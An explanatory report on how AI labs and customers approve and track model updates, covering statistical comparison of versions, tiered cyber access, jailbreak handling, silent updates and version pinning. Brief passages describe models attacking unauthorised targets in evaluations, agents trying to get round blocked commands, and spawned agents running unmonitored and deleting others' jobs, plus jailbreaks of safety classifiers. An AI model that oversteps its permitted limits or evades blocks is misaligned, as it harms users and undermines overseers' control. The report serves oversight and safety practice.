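The method, called DISCERN, uses this in two stages. The lab first chooses a tolerance, say one percentage point. The software counts disagreements, which takes no human grading, and approves the update if it can show that ρ is below the tolerance. Otherwise, it picks disagreements at random for people to grade. It weights each graded case to account for the disagreements it didn't pick, so a disagreement with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times.

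After every case, the software recalculates an interval for Δ. It approves the update if the whole interval is below the tolerance, and raises an alarm if the whole interval is above zero. An approved update may therefore still cause a loss smaller than the tolerance.

Ordinary 95% intervals are valid only if the team looks at the results once. A team that checks every day and stops when it likes the result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Balachandran uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of somewhat wider intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the team can check as often as it wants and stop at any point.

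A language model may help choose which disagreements people grade. A bad choice wastes effort but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected and nobody makes the choice after learning the outcome. Picking cases because users complained about them would break the second condition.

If a lab looks for disagreements between the versions before grading, the number of grades it needs grows roughly with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the share of cases on which the versions disagree and ε is the tolerance. If it grades random cases instead, the number grows with ρ/ε². Looking for disagreements first therefore reduces the number of grades by a factor of about 1/ρ, or 25 if the versions disagree on 4% of cases. Balachandran also proves that no other method can improve on the ρ²/ε² rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

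In his main experiments, the interval missed the true value in one of 4,290 runs. The method caught 651 of 660 regressions of at least two points and never flagged a harmless update. With a tolerance of one point, it approved 56% of the acceptable updates without any grading. When an acceptable update had too many disagreements for that, the method typically needed 327 grades, compared with 2,906 for grading every case.

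Those savings depend on the updates he chose. Most of the harmless ones hardly changed the model's answers, which a lab can't expect after weeks of reinforcement learning. He also tested 70 pairs of language models, but these had at most 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by the standards of a leading lab, and only classified short texts. The two models in a pair disagreed on up to 31% of cases, and the method caught about 92% of the larger regressions. When the mix of cases changed in sudden bursts, the interval missed its target in about 16% of runs, although restarting it every 2,000 cases reduced the failures to 6.5% of the restarted periods.

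The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended writing that a person or model has to judge, which is the most serious limit for AI labs. Two versions asked to draft the same email will almost never use identical words, so ρ would be close to 1 and the saving would vanish. A lab could still use the method for decisions with a few possible outcomes. For example, it could replay an agent's session up to a blocked command and record whether each version stops, asks for permission or tries to get round the block.

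### An error budget for a series of updates

A 5% risk of a wrong verdict on each update soon adds up. Balachandran proposes limiting the total risk for the whole series and giving each update a smaller share than the last, in proportion to 1/*k*² for the *k*th update. With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The total stays within 5% however many updates follow. The tenth update needs only about twice as many grades as the first, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the required certainty.

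With this schedule, there is at least a 95% chance that every verdict in the series is correct. Balachandran presents this as control of bio-creep, and it does control the part that comes from mistaken approvals. But a correct approval still allows a loss just below the tolerance, and those losses can add up, so the lab needs a separate limit on their total. If it will accept a total loss of two points before the next full check, it could allow 0.4 points for each of five updates. However, a tolerance of 0.4 points can take about six times as many grades as a tolerance of one point.

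### A comparison of 10,000 cases

Suppose a lab replays 10,000 cases and the old and new versions make different choices in 400. People grade those 400 and find that the new version did better in 220 and worse in 180. Its net gain is 40 cases in 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary between samples, is about

√(220 + 180) / 10,000 = 0.002

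or 0.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8 points, so the new version is probably a little better, though the evidence is only just strong enough to say so. The lab graded 400 cases instead of 10,000 and lost no information about the difference.

It could have graded even fewer if it only wanted to rule out a large regression. If it had graded a random 100 of the 400 disagreements and they had split 55 to 45, the estimate would still be 0.4 points, but the standard error would be about 0.4. The interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.2 points, which would exclude a loss of one point. These are ordinary intervals, valid for a single look at the data, and DISCERN's would be wider.

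A better average can hide a serious decline in one kind of work. Suppose 500 of the cases are unattended overnight jobs, and they include 60 of the new version's 180 losses but only 10 of its 220 gains. The new version is then ten percentage points worse at overnight work. The lab should calculate separate results for each kind of work it plans to approve. It should also read the 180 losses, because one deleted database matters more than many slightly better summaries.

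The comparison doesn't measure failures that both versions share. Suppose both would wrongly bypass a safety block in 300 of the 9,600 cases where they agree. Nobody grades those cases, and the reported gain is still 0.4 points. Such failures are likely because successive versions usually have much of their training in common. The method can show that a new version is no worse than the old one, but if the lab was wrong to approve the old one, it could repeat the mistake by approving the new one on this basis.

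It helps if people also grade a modest random sample of the cases of agreement. If they grade 300 and find no failures, the shared failure rate in those cases is probably below 1%. That limit is still far too high for rare, severe failures, so the lab would have to look for those with tests designed to provoke them.

### What costly checks encourage

The work needed to check a new version affects which changes a lab makes and how it describes them. If a "minor" update needs a day of automated tests and a "major" one needs weeks of expert work, the team that built an update has a strong reason to call it minor. Someone outside that team should classify the update before seeing the test results.

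Labs also have a reason to bundle changes when checks are expensive, since checking ten changes together costs much less than checking each separately. If the bundle fails, the lab can test half of the changes at a time and find a single faulty one in about four more checks. This doesn't work when the fault comes from a combination of changes, and a team close to a launch may prefer to patch the symptom, as OpenAI first did by editing GPT-4o's system prompt. Bundling is reasonable for changes that engineers can switch off separately, such as prompts and classifiers. It is much riskier to add several new rewards in one training run, because engineers can't remove the effect of just one from the finished weights.

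Making each check less thorough is the easiest saving to overlook, because the list of tests may stay the same while people read fewer transcripts or staff try the model for less time. The lab can make such cuts visible by recording how many expert hours, sessions and days of internal use went into each approval, alongside the figures for the previous version. A drop would sometimes be justified, for instance if better tools had replaced manual work, but the person signing the approval would have to accept that explanation explicitly.

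Some teams will avoid re-checking by staying on an older version, at least until its provider retires it. This can be the right choice for work that the old version does well, since its record keeps growing. But the old version may be more dangerous. Mythos 5, for instance, did far worse than Mythos 5.2 in the weakened-sandbox test. A lab that keeps an older version in service should run its newest tests on that version too, because the tests behind the original approval couldn't cover faults that nobody yet knew to look for.

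## Releasing a version to trusted partners and governments

After checking a version, a lab can let some users do more with it than others. The weights stay the same, and only the safeguards differ. The lab therefore doesn't need one level of protection that suits both a bank's security team and an anonymous stranger. But its approval then depends heavily on who the user is, and knowing that does little to help the lab predict how the model will behave.

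### One set of weights, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same weights to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to the members of Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5. The members already had Mythos Preview for finding flaws in important software.

Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, developing leading AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so the same weights would soon run in at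 least three configurations.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable launched with a hidden safeguard that limited its usefulness for AI research. Anthropic reversed the policy a day later, when researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", and such requests now go openly to an Opus model. A hidden limit is unfair to customers and undermines their testing, because a company that tests the model before adopting it can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the safeguard.

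### The case for each release

Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 was a small step from Mythos Preview, which the same partners already used. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a full working attack in 88.4% of attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On most other cybersecurity tests, it was only slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found it slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview but saw no greater skill at evading safeguards. This was a reasonable argument about capability, but Mythos 5 later behaved the worst of the models in Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

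The case for Fable 5 depended much more on the classifiers. In a test of attacks on the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8. Real attackers would also try to trick the classifiers, or "jailbreak" them. In more than 1,000 hours, participants in an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic therefore had grounds to call the safeguards strong but not unbreakable.

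Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5, including many harmless ones, to the older model.

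It also acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the biology abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Classifiers and user checks don't protect against this theft, because someone who has the weights can run the model without them.

### Three days of public use

Fable 5 was public for three days before Anthropic had to withdraw it. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

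Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

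Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. That seems right on the published evidence. But Anthropic's approval of Fable 5 depended on its classifiers, and the industry had no agreed way to decide how serious a bypass was.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A lab could include such a scale in its approval before release and set the score at which it would withdraw the model.

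Knowing who used Mythos 5 also made it possible to restore access in part. The government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the order. Anthropic had no comparable way to sort Fable 5's public users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

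### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April so that software makers could test their own products before attackers had anything as good, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The decision had little to do with how well the model behaved. This reasoning justifies a delay rather than a permanent restriction, and the delay is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find.

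Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. The figure counts vulnerabilities found rather than fixed, and attackers can still exploit any that remain unfixed.

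Restricting the model also disadvantaged defenders outside the programme. The early rules limited what partners could tell others about their findings, partly because the information might make them targets. Anthropic loosened these rules in May. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers had pressed for the change, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent risk. In June 2026, Axios used the term "cybersecurity's kingmakers" for the labs, which now helped decide which defenders got the best tools.

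Admitting more partners eases that problem but creates more chances for a leak. Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries. If each partner has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 39% with 50 partners (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87% with 200.

Shortly before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release, that it knew of no other developer that did, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, but Anthropic admitted that they blocked more harmless requests than it would have liked.

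### Who qualifies now

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. The merged programme has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the conditions for each.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
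| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed with the US government |
| Main evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Proof of real testing work, such as an accreditation or a client's report | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the tier below doesn't allow |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

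Members without an exemption must accept data retention, which lets Anthropic look for misuse. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Members need separate approval to use the model on customers' behalf. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic enforces some conditions automatically. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in the developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until the number comes down. For other conditions, Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they use strong login checks, replace access keys at least every seven days and, in the upper two tiers, run background checks on staff. An occasional unannounced inspection would make these promises more reliable.

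The access tiers differ greatly in what they allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber challenges. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

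That is a success rate of 68%. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the same benchmark without safeguards. Red Team Access therefore gives users practically the model's full ability for this kind of work. Deciding which organisations to admit to that tier deserves most of the scrutiny, although real-time blocks still apply to a few actions, such as deploying ransomware.

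### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI also vets users before giving them its stronger cyber tools, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It launched the programme in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. In April, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI expanded the programme with tiers that give stronger tools to users who pass stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as an attempt to spread defensive tools more widely while keeping them from criminals.

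The top tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a separate model version, whereas Anthropic mostly removes classifiers from a model it has already tested. Tests of the ordinary GPT-5.4 are therefore weaker evidence about GPT-5.4-Cyber than tests of Fable 5's weights are about Mythos 5. Users of the top tier also had to adjust to three such models in four months.

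On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company designed its extra safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Fortune (2026) connects the change in launch strategy to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that while Astra was delayed, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber and expanded Daybreak, its programme for them.

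OpenAI staged Astra's release by user and by ability. Some cybersecurity customers got it first, followed by other paying customers. Even trusted users didn't get every ability at launch. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra could do defensive work such as reviewing code, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits at first and planned to open such work to Daybreak members later.

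This was more cautious than Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5, which partners could use without cybersecurity safeguards from the first day. It also annoyed customers, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the staggered rollout and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Giving some users access first probably achieved less than the limits on abilities, because defenders can't repair much in a few days. Glasswing's members had two months before Fable 5 came out.

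### What a partner's good record proves

These programmes mainly verify users by checking that a person is real, that an organisation does security work, and that it has permission to attack the systems it tests. These checks protect well against criminals but poorly against a model that attacks the wrong target while working for an honest customer, as Claude models did in evaluations.

Lifting safeguards for trusted users can also remove protection against the model's own mistakes. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it first analysed. A trusted partner works without most of those classifiers, so it needs another way to constrain the model. Anthropic requires controls on outgoing network traffic in its two upper tiers, which can stop a model from acting outside its assigned task as well as an employee from misusing it. A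 list of permitted targets that the partner's network enforces would be better than an instruction in the prompt.

Suppose a security firm uses Mythos Preview for two months without trouble. Its staff keep their accounts safe and test only systems they have permission to test. That record is still useful when the lab decides whether to give the firm Mythos 5. The model also never strayed outside the permitted systems, but this doesn't show that Mythos 5 will behave the same way, because its weights are different.

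Anthropic let everyone with Mythos Preview upgrade to Mythos 5 the day Mythos 5 was released. Its current programme goes further by including the company's most capable models and "new models moving forward" in each tier, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security reports a narrower promise to Glasswing members joining the top tier, that they need no new approval for the models they already use.

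The narrower promise is the better default. A partner shouldn't have to prove its identity again for every release, because Anthropic would learn very little from repeating the check. But a new version could start on copies of the partner's systems while the previous version keeps doing the live work. A penetration-testing firm usually has such copies already, so a two-week trial would add little work. If the new version is much more skilled, the partner's security should also be reviewed again, because a thief could do more with a stolen account.

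Fable 5's public record can't replace the trial of Mythos 5 with partners, even though the two models share the same weights. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with an attack, the classifiers usually pass the request to Opus 4.8. Millions of Fable 5 sessions without incident would therefore include very little of the work that Mythos 5 does for its partners.

### How government systems approve software

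US federal agencies approve a computer system by granting it an *authorisation to operate*. Under the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, staff first classify the system by how much harm a failure could do. They choose and install security controls, which an assessor tests. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the agency monitors the system. A significant change can require a new assessment. Classified systems usually run on separate networks, so a new model version also has to be transferred through an approved process before anyone there can use it.

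This process has much of what AI labs' own rules lack, including a named signatory and a definite boundary around the approved system. But most of the controls cover things like who can log in, what the system records, and whether it encrypts data. A model with new weights can behave differently while all of those controls stay the same. So an agency that treats a model update as routine maintenance could follow its security rules and still miss the most important change.

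The process is also slow. If an approval takes six months and a lab replaces its model every eleven weeks, two successors will have come out before the agency can use the first. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to end such delays by telling officials to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release and making this a primary criterion for buying them.

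A department might know little about a model after 30 days. For Fable 5, that deadline would have fallen on 9 July, when the model would have had only about eleven days of public use because of the export order. Anthropic didn't disclose the incident involving the same weights until 30 July. A fast schedule is reasonable for summarising unclassified documents, but for a system that helps choose military targets, the department would need its own tests, on its own tasks, before the switch.

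Anthropic can't do all of this testing for the government. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it assessed the risk that a misaligned model could undermine decisions in a major government, for example by shaping the information that reaches officials. It relied on a few "very lightweight" tests of government settings. It also wrote that its limited view of how governments use its models made realistic testing harder, particularly testing for a backdoor that an adversary had planted through the training data.

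Anthropic also argued that this danger is smaller because governments are generally slow to adopt new technology and would give its models less to do than Anthropic does. The 30-day rule encourages the opposite. If officials follow it and give the models important work, part of Anthropic's argument will no longer apply when the government most needs it to.

### Who controls the updates

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about whether a government can trust a supplier that keeps some influence over its model. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its systems.

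On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On this view, a supplier that disagrees with how the military uses a model might change the model or stop it from working.

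Anthropic denies that it could do this to a model already in service. In a March court filing, its head of public-sector work wrote that the company had no back door or remote switch in the military's systems and could supply an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

If that description is accurate, Anthropic has little power over the version now running but a great deal over the next one. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to every order, so a supplier could train a new version to refuse certain military tasks, openly or otherwise, and the customer might find out only when using it. The risk that the majority identified is therefore real. But every AI supplier has the same power, including those that accept all the government's terms, and a supplier that states its limits in advance is easier to plan around than one that keeps quiet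 about them.

A federal court in California had ruled differently in August, finding that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, since a government can have a legitimate worry about suppliers in general and still punish one for what it said.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic still reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. After the June export order, it also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

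A contract could settle much of how updates are handled, even if the argument about weapons continued. The supplier would deliver each version as a fixed file and disclose any change in what the model refuses to do. The agency would run its own tests before deciding when to install it, and would keep the previous version in case the new one failed. Neither side could then change the working model alone. The agency would still depend on the supplier to repair faults, and would sometimes have to choose between an old version with known weaknesses and a new one it had barely tested.

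## Keeping an approval tied to the version that runs

An agency that installs a fixed model file on its own network can tell which version it has. Most customers use a model through servers that the provider configures, and many of a lab's own staff use servers that another team configures. The weights or safeguards on those servers may change after the approval, and the people relying on it may have no way to notice.

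### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour towards users, made without public disclosure. A provider can make a silent update without changing the model's weights, for example by loosening a safety classifier or sending some requests to a different model.

Their August 2026 study scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock, that run other companies' models. One author answered a fixed list of questions about each company from public documents, archived web pages and ordinary customer access, and the other checked the evidence behind the scores. These are some of the results for the nine model companies.

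| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to fix an exact version | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the version answering them is the one it tested | 0 |

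Anthropic is the only company that names the version it tested, but only partly, because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A customer who approved that dated version based on the card can't tell whether the card's results came from testing it.

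The study measured disclosure, so it doesn't show how often silent updates happen, and a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. Some documented updates also cause problems. DeepSeek documented all ten releases that it put behind the name "deepseek-chat", but a customer whose approval specified only that name still had its model replaced repeatedly.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a *hash*, a short code computed from its files. If any part of the files changes, the hash changes too. Someone who recorded the hash during testing can later check that the same files are running.

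Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change". A new dangerous ability, or a large shift in capability or refusals, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, a classifier or the request router would require a logged disclosure within a set period.

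The component trigger looks the most useful inside a lab, because software can log every edit and no one has to judge how much behaviour has changed. The drift trigger is easier to defeat, because a provider could keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts steady while its answers to other prompts change. Rotating the prompts or keeping some secret would only partly prevent this. Outsiders would also struggle to check for drift, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. The study therefore recommends legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

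### Safeguards that did not run

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August Risk Report, says this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

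The cause was a flag attached to requests, which Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the flagged traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

The classifiers have covered this traffic since April 2026. The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic noticed the gap, but it reports that Claude Sonnet 5 then read everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same systems, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses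 but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

That is mostly reassuring, but the review was least thorough where a real attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, and that their requests would have looked like ordinary work. Even with no misuse in a sample of 30, there could have been about 35 cases among the 378.

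Anthropic concluded more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agrees with this concern and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. The February Risk Report had not covered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

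In a smaller case from the same August report, by Mowshowitz's account, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent was to start other agents, which ran unmonitored and without permission checks because of old instructions. Anthropic caught the problem only after an agent had deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Approving an agent's permissions is of little use if the agents it starts can have looser ones, so those agents should inherit its limits by default.

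In both cases, some traffic bypassed good safeguards. A lab can check for this with little effort by testing every route to the model each day with a harmless request that the classifier is supposed to block. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day, and a daily test that included their platforms could have reduced the exposure from eleven months to about a day.

### When the provider retires an approved version

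A customer can lose its approved version even if it keeps its configuration stable. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it gave notice that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 instead. After that date, requests to the old model will fail. OpenAI sometimes allows longer. Its *Deprecations* page lists a group of audio models with notice on 20 July 2026 and removal six months later.

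The deadline also depends on where the customer gets the model. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its Copilot coding assistant would drop Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 1 September, while Anthropic's own platform will keep Opus 4.6 until at least February 2027. Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, planned to keep Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it.

Sixty days is a short time to approve a replacement. A customer who runs the new version alongside the old one for the whole period, at 500 sessions a day, will collect 30,000 sessions. If none of them fails, the rule of three only shows that failures are probably rarer than one in 10,000. An agency that needs six months for an authorisation would go about four months without an approved model. Customers do better if they start testing a successor when it comes out. Opus 5.5 was available by 6 October, which left Opus 4.5's users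 more than 100 days to test it.

Even the recommended replacement for a retiring model can change. Make, a company whose customers build automated workflows, told users of Claude Sonnet 4 to move to Sonnet 4.6 in its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Anthropic's page now recommends Sonnet 5.5 instead. Names that don't specify a version cause similar confusion. In a forum post, *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it, and which model it would then point to. An approval should therefore name the exact version the customer tested, even if the provider recommends another.

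Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, provide some evidence of how much a replacement model's decisions can differ from the original's. They asked models to approve or decline each of 50 cases. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommends that users of Llama 3.3 70B move to GPT-OSS 120B. The replacement reached the opposite decision in 19 cases, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Random variation explains little of this, because asking the same model the same question three times changed its decision in only about 2% of cases.

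The 38% reversal rate is a weak guide to other replacements. The sample was small, with a 95% interval from 26% to 52%. Ku and Siddiqui paired these two models only after they had the results, and the models had run with different settings for answer length and reasoning. The models also come from different companies, Meta and OpenAI, so they probably differ more than two successive Claude models would. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a provider's recommended replacement will make the same decisions as the model it replaces.

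Retiring a model also makes its old decisions harder to investigate. Ku and Siddiqui report a median life of about 16.4 months in a sample of 22 retired models from three providers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, but these rules don't require anyone to keep the model available. After a model is retired, a reviewer may be able to read what it decided but not test whether it would have decided differently if one fact had changed. Customers have to run such tests before the retirement date and keep the results.

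A lab is in a better position because it can keep a model's weights, and Anthropic has committed to preserving them long term. But to reproduce an old decision, the lab also needs the system prompt, tools and classifiers that the model had at the time.

### Steps that keep the two together

OWASP, a community that writes software security standards, publishes a standard for AI systems. It has three levels of strictness, from basic controls for every system to advanced ones for critical infrastructure. Its chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* covers changes to models. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has written similar guidance for banks, titled *AI Model Version Pinning*. Most of the steps below come from these two documents.

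1. **Identify everything exactly.** The approval should give the precise model identifier, because general names can move. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* told developers that such names typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Inside a lab, OWASP's chapter calls for digital signatures on the weights, configuration files and safety models, and for software that rejects any file whose signature doesn't match.
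2. **Pin the version.** *Pinning* means continuing to use one fixed version until someone approves another. FINOS recommends an inventory of every pinned version, with an owner for each, and regular audits of what is really running. The inventory should include fallbacks, so an approval for Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps has to cover Opus 4.8 as well.
3. **Log what answered each request.** OWASP's chapter asks customers to record the identifier the provider returned, or to record that it returned none. The log should also show which safeguards ran, since the right model identifier would not have revealed Anthropic's missing classifiers.
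4. **List the changes that void the approval.** Someone should write this list before the first change comes up, when no deadline depends on the answer.
5. **Stop when the identity is unknown.** For its strictest level, OWASP's chapter says that a system should refuse to run, or wait for explicit approval, if the provider doesn't reveal enough to verify the model.

The fourth step might produce a list like this one.

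| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| Different weights, including a compressed copy | Void, unless the change passes a check that the lab approved in advance |
| A required safeguard is off or missing on any route | Suspended at once |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Doesn't cover the new use |
| A new host or fallback model | Doesn't cover that route until someone tests it |
| Unexplained drift on fixed test prompts | Suspended for unattended work |
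| A stricter classifier | Stands, with a logged notice and a quick test |
| Notice of retirement | Ends before the retirement date |

The fifth step will sometimes cause an outage over a trivial fault, such as a missing field in a reply. Such outages are acceptable for an agent that can change company code, but probably not for a tool that summarises meetings. A lab could let low-risk uses continue with a warning while it finds out which version is running.

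A customer of an outside provider also has to trust the provider's version identifier, so it should test the model's behaviour as well. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* warns that outputs vary even when a version is pinned, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed. Suppose a customer repeats the same 500 decisions every day, and about 2% of them normally come out differently by chance. It would expect about 10 differences a day, and 20 or more only about once a year. If a silent update altered another 4% of the decisions, the customer would see about 30 differences, and an alarm set at 20 would almost always go off. The customer could then stop unattended work and ask the provider what had changed.

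### What users can understand about an update

Even when a provider announces every update, users may not understand what has changed for them. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term *update opacity* for cases in which experts can't explain why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one on the same input. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that this undermines the justification for relying on the system. People learn from experience when to trust a system and when to check it, and an update can make that experience misleading without their noticing.

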